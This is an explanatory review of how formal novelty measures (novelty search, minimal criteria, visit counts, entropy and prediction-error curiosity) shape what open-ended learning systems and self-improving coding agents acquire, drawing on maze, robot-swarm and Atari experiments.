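# How formal definitions of novelty shape what open-ended learning systems acquire

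## What a novelty formula does inside an open-ended learner

Open-ended learning is a branch of artificial intelligence concerned with systems that keep acquiring new behaviours, or producing new things, without a final goal. In most machine learning, by contrast, engineers set a task, an algorithm gets better at it, and the run stops when the score stops rising. The usual model for open-ended learning is biological evolution, which *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) compares to one run of a single algorithm that has kept producing new things for billions of years. At the time, computer versions had come nowhere near that. Even programs designed to diverge stopped producing anything interesting within days, because the mazes and walking robots they worked on allow only so much variety.

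Researchers have not settled on a definition of open-endedness. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) collects several, including the continual production of new kinds of adaptation and the possibility of an indefinite increase in complexity, and finds no standard measure for any of them. Much recent work cites *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which calls a system open-ended for a given observer if that observer finds its products both novel and learnable. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) objects that a learner could keep producing novel and learnable things forever without getting better at anything.

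Under any of these definitions, an open-ended learner can produce far more than it can store or practise. Small random changes to a robot's controller, for instance, yield thousands of slightly different ways of falling over. The system therefore needs a rule for choosing which artifacts are worth pursuing, where an artifact is anything the system produces and may keep, such as a behaviour, a task, a design or a program. Often the rule is a formula that gives each artifact a novelty score, a number for how new it is. Much of the trouble with these formulas arises because being new is not the same as being interesting, that is, worth pursuing.

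### The loop

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, describe open-ended learning as two alternating phases. The system learns from the data and tasks it has, then uses what it has learned to generate new ones. They argue that engineers now understand the learning phase well, and that the open problem is generating data and tasks from which the system can still learn.

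The loop has four steps: generate an artifact, score it, keep or practise it if the score is good enough, and generate the next artifact from what was kept. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly pure example, a system built to improve programming agents. It starts with a single agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. In each round the system picks an agent from its archive, the stored record of earlier artifacts. That agent reads the logs of its own test attempts, then proposes and makes one change to its own code. The system tests the altered agent on programming tasks and archives it if it still runs and can still edit code. After 80 rounds the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on a software repair benchmark, compared with 20% for the starting agent.

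Some open-ended learners have no archive of this sort. Instead, a single agent chooses what to practise next, and the score serves as its reward. The system keeps only the changes in the agent itself, but the loop is the same because what the agent practises now determines what it can attempt later.

### Why researchers gave up fixed goals

The argument for leaving out the goal, even when there is one, is that following a measure of progress towards it can lead away from it. Researchers in evolutionary computation call this problem deception. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates it with a toy, the woven finger trap. The goal is to free the fingers, but pulling them apart tightens the weave, and the way out is to push them further in. Anyone who measured progress by how nearly free the fingers were would reject that push.

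A stepping stone is something of little value in itself that can lead to something valuable. Escaping a finger trap takes only one, pushing the fingers inward, and people find it quickly. Harder problems may need a long series of stepping stones, and nobody knows in advance what they look like. Stanley gives an example from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking the ones they liked. One line of images had led to a skull. When a program tried to reach the skull by favouring images that resembled it, the results were still terrible after 30,000 generations. Stanley concluded that the images on the way to the skull do not look like a skull, and that a more accurate measure of resemblance would have made the results worse.

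If closeness to the goal cannot identify stepping stones, a search needs another criterion. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, proposed novelty and tested it on simulated robots in two mazes with dead ends that pass close to the exit. In the harder maze, selecting robots that stopped where few others had stopped succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for selecting robots that finished near the exit and 4 for selecting at random. In the easier maze, both novelty search and goal-driven search succeeded in every run, but goal-driven search needed about three times as many trials.

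This result is striking, but the hard maze was designed to be deceptive, and a robot's stopping place happens to be the right thing to measure in a maze. The experiment shows that dropping the goal can help, but not that new things are stepping stones in general. That remains an assumption, though a popular one. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) still calls the accumulation of stepping stones the dominant way of thinking about open-ended discovery.

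### Three choices in every formula

Whoever writes a novelty formula has to settle what it measures about an artifact, what it compares the artifact with, and what the resulting score is for. A recent system for evolving programming agents makes all of this visible in a few lines. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, run each agent on a fixed set of probe tasks and write down a one for each task solved and a zero for each task failed. That string of ones and zeros is the behaviour description, the list of measurements by which the system compares behaviours. The novelty of an agent is its average distance from the four agents in the archive whose strings are most like its own. The distance is close to 0 for two agents that solve the same tasks and 1 for two that have no solved task in common. The system then ranks possible parents by

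score = performance × √novelty

and takes the top two. Suppose one agent solves 60% of its tasks and has a novelty of 0.16, while another solves 50% and has a novelty of 0.36. Their scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so the weaker but more unusual agent comes out ahead. The square root keeps novelty in check: an agent must be four times as novel to double its score, but only twice as good.

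Because agents are described by the probe tasks they solve, two agents with entirely different code count as the same if they solve the same tasks. An agent that fails every task has nothing in common with any other, so the distance formula alone gives it the highest possible novelty. Multiplying novelty by performance stops it from becoming a parent, as does an entry test that discards agents that cannot do basic coding.

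Definitions of novelty differ in what they compare an event with. In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) separate two comparisons that the literature often conflates. An event is novel in their strict sense if it doesn't match anything in the learner's memory, and surprising if it differs from what the learner expected at that moment. A familiar event at an unexpected moment is therefore surprising but not novel. The comparison can also be made outside the learner. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) defines novelty relative to an observer, which may be a human user or an algorithm, and two observers may disagree about whether the same thing is new.

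A formula can even do without a description. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents that perform well and have few children so far. *Hyperagents* (2026), whose selection rule is similar, presents this as a balance of performance and novelty. *RSI-Opt* (2026), which applies the same kind of loop to agents that write optimizers for model training, gives the weight of a parent as

sigmoid(λ(s − m)) / (1 + n)

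where s is the parent's score, m the median score in the archive, n the number of its children, and λ sets how sharply the weight rises with the score. The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so a parent exactly at the median has a weight of 0.5 before it has any children and 0.1 once it has four. What counts as new here is a starting point that the search has seldom used. Two almost identical agents without children both get full weight, because nothing in the formula looks at what they do.

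Novelty detection uses much the same mathematics as open-ended learning, but it uses the novelty score to recognize unfamiliar inputs, as in medical diagnosis, surveillance or security. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) defines novelty through a measure of dissimilarity from past experience and a threshold above which an input counts as novel. It adds a separate measure, regret, for whether the novelty harmed performance on the task. In the paper's example, an agent balancing a pole on a moving cart does just as well when gravity changes, although the changed world is plainly new. If a detector misjudges such a case, the result is a false alarm or a missed novelty. An open-ended learner that makes the same mistake also builds its next inputs from it.

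### How a score shapes what comes later

Because the learner makes new artifacts out of old ones, a decision to keep or discard one artifact also affects everything that might have come from it. In an example from Stanley and colleagues, a search that selects for immediate performance discards a precursor to wings and so loses flight too. These losses compound. If a valuable artifact is five steps away and the rule keeps the right stepping stone four times out of five, the chance of reaching the artifact is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the rule keeps it half the time, the chance falls to 3%. Real searches usually have more than one route and more than one attempt, so their chances are better than this, but they still fall as the rule discards more stepping stones.

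The choices of description, comparison and use can each cause a different problem. If the description omits a difference, that difference adds nothing to an artifact's score, and the learner will keep artifacts that have it only by luck. If the comparison covers only the current population, the learner can forget an old behaviour, rediscover it and count it as new, which is one reason Lehman and Stanley keep a permanent archive. A low score matters much more when it keeps an artifact out of the archive than when it only makes the artifact unlikely to be chosen as a parent. The Darwin Gödel Machine leaves every archived agent some chance of being picked, and *RSI-Opt* archives every valid child, including those that score below their parent, so both systems can still use a misjudged stepping stone later.

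There is some evidence that keeping lower-scoring agents helps. The ancestry of the best agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on software repairs includes two versions that scored worse than their parents, in rounds 4 and 56. A rule that required improvement at every step would have ended that lineage. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without an archive, always modifying the latest working version, and it did worse. This comparison supports keeping old agents, but it provides less evidence about how much the bonus for having few children adds.

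The results of Weng and colleagues need similar care, because their system differs from its baseline both in how it selects parents and in letting agents learn from one another's logs. With the same number of evolved agents, it reached 71.0% on the software benchmark, against 56.7% for the baseline, which was modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine. They credit the gain mainly to the sharing. They argue that earlier systems waste much of the diversity in their archives because agents on separate branches cannot use each other's discoveries. If they are right, selecting agents by a good novelty score can fill an archive with potentially useful discoveries that later agents never build on.

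### Four candidates under four rules

The table below gives an invented example of a household robot choosing what to pursue next. It ranks four candidates from 1 (most worth pursuing) to 4, with an equals sign marking ties. The behaviour description is the final position of every object the robot can move.

| Candidate | Distance from past behaviour: how unlike earlier outcomes is it? | Surprise: how badly did the robot predict it? | Learning progress: how much has the robot lately improved at it? | A person's judgement: does it seem worth pursuing? |
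|---|---|---|---|---|
| A screen of random static | 4 (no object moves) | 1 (no frame is predictable) | 2= (nothing to learn) | 4 |
| The tenth rearrangement of the same cutlery | 3 (close to the other nine) | 4 (the robot knows the result) | 2= (already mastered) | 3 |
| A half-learned skill of opening doors | 2 (the door swings wider than before) | 3 (partly predictable) | 1 (success is rising) | 1 |
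| Repairing a watch, far beyond the robot | 1 (parts scattered as never before) | 2 (the robot has no idea what will happen) | 2= (no improvement yet) | 2 |

Each column ranks the candidates differently, so robots that followed different columns for a month would end up with different skills. A robot following surprise would sit in front of the static, while one following learning progress would go to the doors. Learning progress scores the other three candidates equally, even though the robot can learn nothing from one, has already learned all it can from another, and may learn a great deal from the third later on.

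The person's column looks the most sensible, partly because the imagined person knows what the robot can do. Someone who didn't know that might well have put the watch first. Herrmann and Schmidhuber make the same point about language models that replace human judges, since what a human would want to learn next need not be what a machine can learn from next. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) adds that agents that use such a model to judge what is interesting do so without comparing its judgments with what people actually select.

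The distance column is the least stable of the four. If distance is measured between raw images from the robot's camera instead of between object positions, the static moves from last place to first, even though nothing in the room has changed. This is because every frame of static differs from every earlier frame in thousands of pixels.

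## Novelty as distance from past behaviour

Novelty search scores an artifact by how far its behaviour lies from behaviour the search has already produced. In 2011, Lehman and Stanley followed their 2008 paper with a second task and a series of tests of the behaviour description. Researchers still use the formula almost unchanged. *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026), for example, uses the same average distance and the same kind of threshold for entering the archive.

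### The algorithm step by step

In the maze experiments, each artifact is a small neural network that steers a simulated robot. The network receives the distance to the nearest obstacle in six directions and a rough bearing to the goal, and it controls turning and speed. A program called NEAT breeds the networks. It starts with very small ones, mutates and recombines them, and occasionally adds a node or a connection, so the networks can become more complex over a run. Novelty search replaces only the score that decides which networks reproduce.

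To score a network, the program lets its robot drive for 400 time steps and records where it stops. Those two coordinates are the whole behaviour description. The program then finds the k nearest stopping places in the current population and the archive, and averages the distances to them:

novelty(x) = [d(x, μ₁) + d(x, μ₂) + … + d(x, μₖ)] / k

Here x is the new stopping place, μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours, and d is the distance between two places. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 and found that moderate changes to it made little difference.

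If the score exceeds a threshold, the behaviour enters the archive permanently. In the 2008 version, the threshold falls by 5% if 2,500 trials pass without a new entry and rises by 20% if more than four behaviours enter in that time. Every behaviour also has a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its score. The networks with the highest scores then reproduce, and the cycle starts again. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only so that it can stop the search.

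Suppose k is 2 and earlier robots stopped at (0,0), (2,0) and (0,2). A new robot stops at (3,3), inside the maze. Its two nearest neighbours are (2,0) and (0,2), each √10 away, so it scores about 3.2. Another robot leaves through a gap in the outer wall and stops at (30,0). Its two nearest neighbours are 28 and 30 away, so it scores 29, nine times as much. The 2011 version squares the distances, so the two robots score 10 and 842.

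A behaviour scores lower once other robots have shown it. After (3,3) enters the archive, a second robot that stops there scores only 1.6, while one that gets round the next wall to (3,6) scores 4. The formula therefore draws the search into unreached corridors inside the maze, and further out once a robot is outside it. If (30,0) joins the original three endpoints, a robot that keeps going to (60,0) scores 44, and driving further is rewarded for as long as there is open ground.

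### What the search found

Lehman and Stanley argue that a search for novelty need not go on forever without finding anything useful, even though there are endlessly many ways to be new, because the task itself limits what can happen. Countless different networks bring a robot to the same spot, and the behaviour description counts them all as one behaviour. Walls limit the number of spots where a robot can stop. Early robots mostly run into a wall, but once the search has tried the easy ways of doing that, only a robot that avoids the walls for a while can stop somewhere new. They add that because NEAT starts with small networks, the search moves from simple behaviours to complicated ones, which a blind enumeration would not do.

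In the maze experiments, novelty search and goal-seeking search ran with identical NEAT settings, and both scores depended only on where the robot stopped, so the difference in results comes from the scoring rule. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 runs, taking about 35,000 trials on average out of a permitted 250,000. Goal-seeking search solved it in 3 runs. A later passage of the 2011 paper gives 4, but this is probably a slip, because both papers give 3 in their main results and 4 is the number for random selection. On the easier maze, novelty search also found smaller networks, with an average of 25 connections compared with 67 for goal-seeking search.

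Because mazes suit novelty search, Lehman and Stanley also tested it on a simulated two-legged robot that had to learn to walk. The robot had contact sensors in its feet but no sense of balance. The program described its behaviour by recording the position of its centre of mass once a second for 15 seconds. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.0 metres on average, against 2.9 metres for a search that selected for distance walked. The longest walks were 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. More than 40% of the runs that selected for distance settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, such as lunging forward and falling, which gain some distance quickly but are a poor basis for learning to walk.

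Storing every novel behaviour can end up requiring a lot of computation, because each new score requires a search through the archive. In a further 40 runs on the hard maze, Lehman and Stanley capped the archive at 250 entries and overwrote the oldest when it was full. All 40 runs succeeded, in about the same number of trials as before.

### Removing two walls

One way to test the argument that the task limits the search is to remove those limits. Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, so that robots could drive out into a large empty area. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and goal-seeking search in 2 of 100, a difference that is not statistically significant.

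In a closed maze, a robot can reach a new place only by getting better at avoiding walls. The walls therefore partly serve as a goal, because they make the novelty score indirectly reward navigation. In open space, the robot can reach a new place just by heading in a slightly different direction, so its network can keep scoring well without learning anything about mazes.

Goal-seeking search did just as badly, so the result is not a reason to return to goals, but it does limit what we can conclude from the 39 successes. Novelty search found the exit because it was one of a limited number of places left to go in that maze. Even with all its walls in place, the maze allows only so many interesting behaviours. Lehman and Stanley point out that the search could keep producing robots that stop at slightly different points long after one has reached the exit, and that a human observer would find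 these unimpressive.

### What the description can leave out

Any description of behaviour treats some different behaviours as the same, which the papers call conflation. For instance, describing a robot by where it stops conflates all the routes that lead there. Less conflation could help by preserving more information, or hurt by creating far more ways to be new. Lehman and Stanley tested both possibilities on the closed hard maze.

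To avoid treating different behaviours as the same, the researchers recorded the robot's position up to 200 times during its run, producing a description of 400 numbers. Two robots that took different routes to the same endpoint now counted as different. Although this allowed far more possible descriptions, novelty search still solved the maze consistently, with no significant loss of speed.

To merge more behaviours, they laid a grid over the maze and treated all stopping places in the same square as one. They tried 24 grids, from 2 by 2 upwards, with 40 runs each. Only 4 of these 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 trials. With the worst grid, 4 by 4, which distinguishes just 16 behaviours, the search needed about 117,000 trials on average, roughly three times as many as with exact coordinates. All spots within a square of a coarse grid score the same, but a robot that happens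 to end up in a new square scores well, and the search continues from there.

Novelty search did much worse when the description was a single number, the robot's distance from the goal. It solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs, which is more than goal-seeking search but far fewer than 39. This description treats all points at the same distance from the goal as identical. For example, one robot might stop in a dead end 20 units from the goal, while another sets off on the long way round and also stops 20 units from the goal. If many robots have already stopped in the dead end, the second robot gets a low novelty score even though it has reached a part of the maze that none of them reached.

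Lehman and Stanley conclude that what is merged matters more than how much is merged. Merging harms the search when it hides a stepping stone. A grid merges neighbouring places, so a robot that has made good progress still looks different from one that is stuck, whereas distance from the goal merges places on opposite sides of the maze. They add that merging probably helps when a feature of behaviour is irrelevant to the task, because the search then doesn't have to explore that feature.

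This explains the results well, but it is easier to apply afterwards than in advance. To decide whether a description of behaviour hides stepping stones, a designer must have some idea of what they look like, and novelty search was supposed to work without that knowledge. Still, the designer needs to know only which features of behaviour matter, not how they affect success or in which order the learner should acquire them.

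### Four numbers that did worse than a hundred

Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, encountered the problem of irrelevant features with groups of simulated robots. In their first task, seven robots scattered over a three-metre square had to gather in one place. One description of the group's behaviour recorded the robots' average distance from the group's centre every five seconds, giving 50 numbers. A second used 50 numbers to record how many clusters they formed, and a third combined the two into 100 numbers. With the combined description, novelty search did as well as a search that selected for gathering. It also found solutions that the other search avoided, such as following the walls until the robots met. Robots that head for the walls move apart at first, which a measure of gathering penalizes.

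In the second, harder task, five robots had to share a charging station that held only one at a time. A robot that never moved would run out of energy after 200 seconds of a 250-second trial, so each robot had to find the station and then give it up to others. Goal-seeking search came close to the best possible score in 10 of 30 runs and produced nothing viable in another 10. Novelty search with two measurements (the share of robots that survived and the average energy of those still alive) did reliably well, and its best solutions kept four or five robots alive.

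Gomes and colleagues then added two more measurements, the robots' average speed and their average distance from the station. Performance fell significantly. The search produced many different speeds and distances, but in nearly all of the regions it explored, at most one robot survived.

The scale of the measurements, which each run from 0 to 1, helps to explain this. Saving one robot out of five moves the survival measurement by 0.2. Raising the average speed from a tenth of the maximum to nine tenths moves the speed measurement by 0.8, and the robots can do that even if they all run out of energy. Novelty is therefore much easier to gain through speed than through survival, so speed evolves first. The scores of these runs were still rising when the experiment ended after 400 generations, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

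Novelty search found one of the most economical solutions less often with two measurements than with four. In this solution, a robot charges, moves a short way off and waits almost motionless until it needs energy again. Novelty search found it less often because the smaller description left out speed and so didn't show that the robot was standing still.

### Does a long description make distance meaningless?

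Describing behaviour with 400 numbers did no harm in the maze, but adding just two numbers to the description did a good deal of harm in the charging-robot experiment. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021) point out in *BR-NS* that, for many distributions of points, the distances to the nearest and furthest neighbours become almost equal as the number of dimensions grows. A score based on nearest neighbours would then do little to distinguish new behaviours from familiar ones, which makes the maze result seem even odder.

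If behaviours are described by two numbers, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the distance between two random descriptions can be anything from almost 0 to 1.4. With 400 such numbers, about 95% of pairs are between 7.7 and 8.6 apart, so almost every behaviour is about as far from its neighbours as from everything else.

The argument assumes that the numbers vary independently, but a robot's successive positions do not. With 200 samples in 400 time steps, the program records a position every two steps, and the robot barely moves in between. Most lists of 400 numbers describe a robot that jumps around the maze impossibly fast. The lists that a real path can produce fill a tiny part of the space, and a few facts, such as which turnings the robot took, account for most of the differences between them. Gomes and colleagues explain their success with 50 and 100 numbers in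 the same way. The descriptions their search produced differed much less than random ones would, because a robot cannot cross the arena between two samples. The two halves of the 100-number description are also related, since robots close to the centre of the group cannot form many separate clusters.

Lehman and Stanley explain the maze result differently. Chaotic paths usually need large networks, and NEAT starts with small ones, so it reaches the orderly paths first. This may well have helped, but it cannot be enough on its own, because Gomes and colleagues also used NEAT and their search still wasted effort on speed.

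Salehi and colleagues argue their objection from theory and leave testing it to later work. Their experiment with a long description of behaviour used a four-legged robot in a large maze and recorded 16 positions along its path, or 32 numbers. Every method they compared, including ordinary novelty search, solved the task within the first hundred generations. They ran each experiment only three times and also rewarded the robot for reaching the target areas, so the result is weak evidence for or against the objection.

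However, they found that when the archive had room for 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 entries, the novelty of earlier populations fell at first and then rose again, so the search risked returning to old behaviours and counting them as new. Larger archives seemed to reduce the effect, so the cap of 250 that worked in the maze, where descriptions had only two numbers, may not work for longer descriptions. But large archives are slow to search. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (2026) notes that, as descriptions get longer, the usual index for finding neighbours becomes no faster than checking every entry. Its own descriptions of 784 numbers were manageable because the archive had only 1,000 cells.

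These results suggest that the length of a description is a poor guide to whether it will work. A better guide is whether a robot can easily score as new in ways that have nothing to do with the task. It could not do so when the description was the 400 numbers of the maze path, because inside closed walls a robot can produce a very different path only by navigating differently. It could when the description was average speed, and also in the maze without outer walls, even though the description there had only two numbers and both were relevant. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020) gives a still simpler case. If the description were the direction the robot faces at the end, a robot turning on the spot could produce every possible behaviour without exploring the maze.

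This account fits the evidence, but none of these experiments tests it directly. A direct test would keep the maze and the length of the description fixed, and replace some of the positions along the path with numbers that the robot could vary freely. If the account is right, performance should fall as the share of these numbers grows.

### Minimal criteria

In 2010, Lehman and Stanley proposed minimal criteria novelty search as an early remedy for aimless wandering. An artifact must pass a basic test before its novelty counts, and those that fail cannot reproduce. The idea comes from their view of natural evolution, in which organisms may live in vastly different ways as long as they reproduce. In the worked example, a suitable test would be whether the robot stopped inside the maze. The robot at (30,0) would then lose its score of 29, and the one at (3,3) would rank higher.

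On two maze tasks, this version found solutions more consistently than either novelty search or goal-seeking search. Gomes and colleagues list its drawbacks. Choosing the test takes knowledge of the task, and a badly chosen test can rule out useful behaviours. If no artifact in the first population passes, the search selects at random, so the designer may have to supply a starting artifact that passes. A very strict test also wastes trials, because most mutations of a passing artifact will fail.

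Their own version starts with a minimum task score that everything meets and raises it gradually. In each generation, the program compares the current minimum with the population's median score. If the median is higher, the program raises the minimum by a quarter of the difference, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With a minimum of 0.20 and a median of 0.40, the next minimum would be 0.25.

On the charging task with four measurements, this version clearly beat plain novelty search, and so did a weighted sum of 75% novelty and 25% task score. With two measurements, the three methods did about equally well. The extra guidance thus helped mainly when the description offered an easy distraction. Neither combination narrowed the range of behaviours found.

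A rising minimum on the task score brings back some of the pressure that novelty search was meant to remove. In the hard maze, the route to the exit passes through places that are further from the exit than the dead ends are. A minimum based on closeness to the exit could eliminate robots on that route, depending on how fast it rises. A requirement such as staying inside the maze avoids this risk because it doesn't favour any direction.

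Recent systems often combine novelty with a test of quality. *SCOPE* (2026), which evolves search policies for optimization problems, compares candidates on novelty only within a group of sufficient quality, because novelty alone could preserve policies that are different but consistently ineffective. *MGPO* (2026), a method for designing proteins, measures novelty as the mean distance to the three nearest entries in an archive. A new design can replace its closest rival through novelty only if it is more novel by a set margin and its quality is not too far below the best. Researchers still use plain novelty search when variety is itself the goal, as in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025), which applies it to descriptions that a neural network learned from videos of robot swarms.

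### Selecting for offspring that vary

Besides affecting what artifacts do, novelty search affects which kinds of artifact survive. *On the Benefits of Divergent Search for Evolved Representations* hypothesizes that rewarding divergence may indirectly favour lineages that are good at diverging further, a capacity that biologists and computer scientists call evolvability.

Doncieux and colleagues measured evolvability by making thousands of mutated copies of an individual and testing how varied their behaviour was. For robot controllers in the hard maze, they laid a 50 by 50 grid over the maze, counted the squares the copies reached, and measured how evenly the copies spread over them. The copies took no part in the evolution. The researchers did the same for a robotic arm that pushes a ball around an arena. In both tasks, copies of individuals from novelty search reached more squares, and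 covered them more evenly, than copies of individuals from goal-seeking or random selection. The networks in these experiments had a fixed structure, so the effect doesn't depend on NEAT, which evolves the structure as well.

The advantage persisted long after the population had reached every part of the maze it could. No place was new by then, but novelty scores kept changing. When many robots have recently stopped in one area, the archive and population become crowded there, so the area's novelty score falls and other areas score as relatively new again. The next robots to survive are those that stop far from the crowd, and so usually far from where their parents stopped, which means that a controller whose offspring all behave much as it does soon has no descendants.

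To check this explanation, Doncieux and colleagues stopped the search partway, replaced the population with random individuals and restarted it. In some runs they also froze the set of behaviours that the program used for comparison. Evolvability recovered quickly when the set kept changing but stayed low when it was frozen, although the program was still selecting for distance from past behaviour. They also tried a formula that scored each behaviour by how far it lay outside the region explored so far. This formula also measures distance from past behaviour, but it lowered evolvability in the long run because, once the population had reached the edge of the possible behaviours, the survivors were those whose offspring stayed there.

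Earlier studies had found the reverse, with novelty search producing less evolvable individuals than goal-seeking search. One used a walking robot and another a maze with narrow corridors. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that solutions in such tasks are too fragile, because most mutations make the robot fall over or hit a wall close to the start, so hardly any lineage can move from one novel area to another. The maze study also had a small population of 25. This explanation is plausible, though they did not test it. *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (2023) similarly proposes that novelty search may get stuck at points of low evolvability, much as goal-seeking search gets stuck in dead ends.

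The capacity to vary is useful when nobody knows which behaviour will matter next, but selecting for it can lose good behaviours. A robot with a good gait stops being novel once similar gaits fill the archive, and novelty search may replace it before it has produced enough offspring for some of them to walk well. Quality diversity algorithms may avoid this loss because they keep the best example of each kind of behaviour, so a good walker stays in the archive until a better one of the same kind appears.

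## Novelty as rarity or surprise

Novelty search needs a measure of distance between behaviours, but other formulas score an event by how rarely the learner has encountered it or how badly the learner predicted it. Most of these formulas come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Some tasks give no reward for thousands of steps, so researchers add a novelty bonus to the task's reward. If the task gives no reward at all, the agent learns from the bonus alone.

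### Counting visits

The simplest bonus needs only a table of how many times the agent has visited each state. A state is a situation the agent can be in, such as standing in a particular square of a maze, and N is the number of visits to it. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gives two versions from earlier work, 1/N and 1/√N. With the second, the bonus is 1 on the first visit to a state, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The agent therefore gets the largest bonuses for visiting the states it has visited least.

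The square root makes the bonus fade more slowly. An agent that stays in one state for 10,000 steps collects a total of about 10 under 1/N and about 200 under 1/√N, while an agent that visits 10,000 different states collects 10,000 under either. With a limited number of states, both bonuses eventually shrink towards zero everywhere. This is fine if the bonus is only meant to help the agent find a task's reward, but an open-ended learner loses its incentive once it has visited every state often enough, regardless of what it learned there.

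Most environments have too many states to count each one in a table. In a video game with moving enemies, an agent may never see exactly the same screen twice, so nearly every count is 0 or 1. Pseudo-counts avoid this problem by using a model to estimate how common each screen is. An unseen screen can then have a count above zero if it resembles familiar ones. Burda and colleagues report that an agent given a bonus of this kind reached 15 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms with traps, keys and locked doors.

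### When two states are the same

Any count depends on a rule for when two states are the same. If every pixel counts, a black-and-white screen of 100 by 100 pixels showing random static has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible frames. The agent will never see the same one twice, so every frame gets the full bonus, however long the agent watches. If the rule compares only average brightness, rounded to the nearest 10%, practically every frame is classed as 50%, because about half of the 10,000 random pixels will be white. After 10,000 frames, a 1/√N bonus has fallen to 0.01.

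The brightness rule deals with the static, but if a room looks equally bright with its door open or closed, the agent gains nothing by opening the door. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that when there are more possible objects than a system can ever encounter, what counts as uncommon depends entirely on how the designer groups them. The designer faces the same difficulty when choosing a behaviour description in novelty search.

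### Spreading visits evenly

Maximum-entropy exploration scores the agent's whole record of visits at once. If p(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, the entropy of its visits is

H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

with the sum running over all states. Using logarithms to base 2 gives the result in bits. An agent that spends 97% of its time in one room and 1% in each of three others has an entropy of 0.24 bits. If it divides its time equally among the four rooms, it reaches the maximum of 2 bits.

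Like a count bonus, this formula pushes the agent towards places it has neglected, but it also sets an end point of equal time in every place. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that learning stagnates at that point. Suppose one of the four rooms contains a piano and the others are empty. To get the highest score, the agent would have to spend three quarters of its time in the empty rooms, and staying longer at the piano would lower its score.

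Defining the states more finely helps a little. If the state includes the notes the agent plays, new tunes are new states and the maximum entropy rises. But the maximum for K states is log₂K, so doubling the number of states adds only one bit. An agent that can build things might never run out of new states, yet the formula gives equal weight to a new machine and a new arrangement of the same furniture.

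### Rewarding bad predictions

Prediction-error curiosity starts from a model that the agent trains to predict what will happen next. The worse the prediction, the higher the reward. In a second paper from the same year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, write the reward as

r = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a)

where x is what the agent sees, a is its action, x′ is what it sees next, and φ turns a picture into a list of features. If the model gave the actual outcome a probability of one half, the reward is 1 bit, and if it gave it one eighth, the reward is 3 bits. In practice, the researchers used the squared difference between the predicted and actual features, which is equivalent, apart from scaling, if the errors follow a bell curve of fixed width. As the model improves, familiar places pay less and the agent moves on.

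The choice of features matters a great deal, because a model that predicts raw pixels can have large errors over small, irrelevant details. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) describes a test in a version of the game Doom where the only reward was for finding a distant vest. When the vest was furthest away, neither an agent without curiosity nor one that predicted pixels ever succeeded, while an agent with learned features achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs. Those features came from a network trained to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it, so they tend to keep what the agent can influence and drop the rest.

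Burda and colleagues then trained agents with curiosity and no task reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can give away the goal. In Breakout, an agent that only tries to stay alive gets a high score. They used the game scores only to evaluate the agents afterwards. Curious agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games with learned features, and in 70% with features from an untrained network with random weights.

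Some of these agents learned a surprising amount. One discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. When a curious agent controlled both sides of Pong, the rallies grew so long that the software running the game failed. In Breakout, the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated as the ball knocks them out, so playing well leads to less predictable screens, while losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times.

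Beating random play is a weak test, though, and in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works in so many games because their designers lead players from one new thing to the next. If so, the results are weaker evidence about environments that weren't designed to be played.

### The noisy television

Suppose an agent can either watch a display that shows eight pictures in a fixed order or roll a fair die. At first, its model gives each picture a probability of one eighth, so each picture carries 3 bits of surprise, while each roll carries about 2.6. As the model learns the order, the surprise from the display falls to zero, but the surprise from the die stays at about 2.6 bits. An agent that seeks prediction error therefore switches to the die before it has finished learning the order.

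In the thought experiment known as the noisy-television problem, a curious agent rewarded for prediction error keeps watching a screen of static. Prediction error is high both for what the agent has not yet learned and for what it cannot learn, and the reward does not distinguish the two. Even with a perfect model, the average reward equals the entropy of the outcome, so the agent seeks out whatever is most random.

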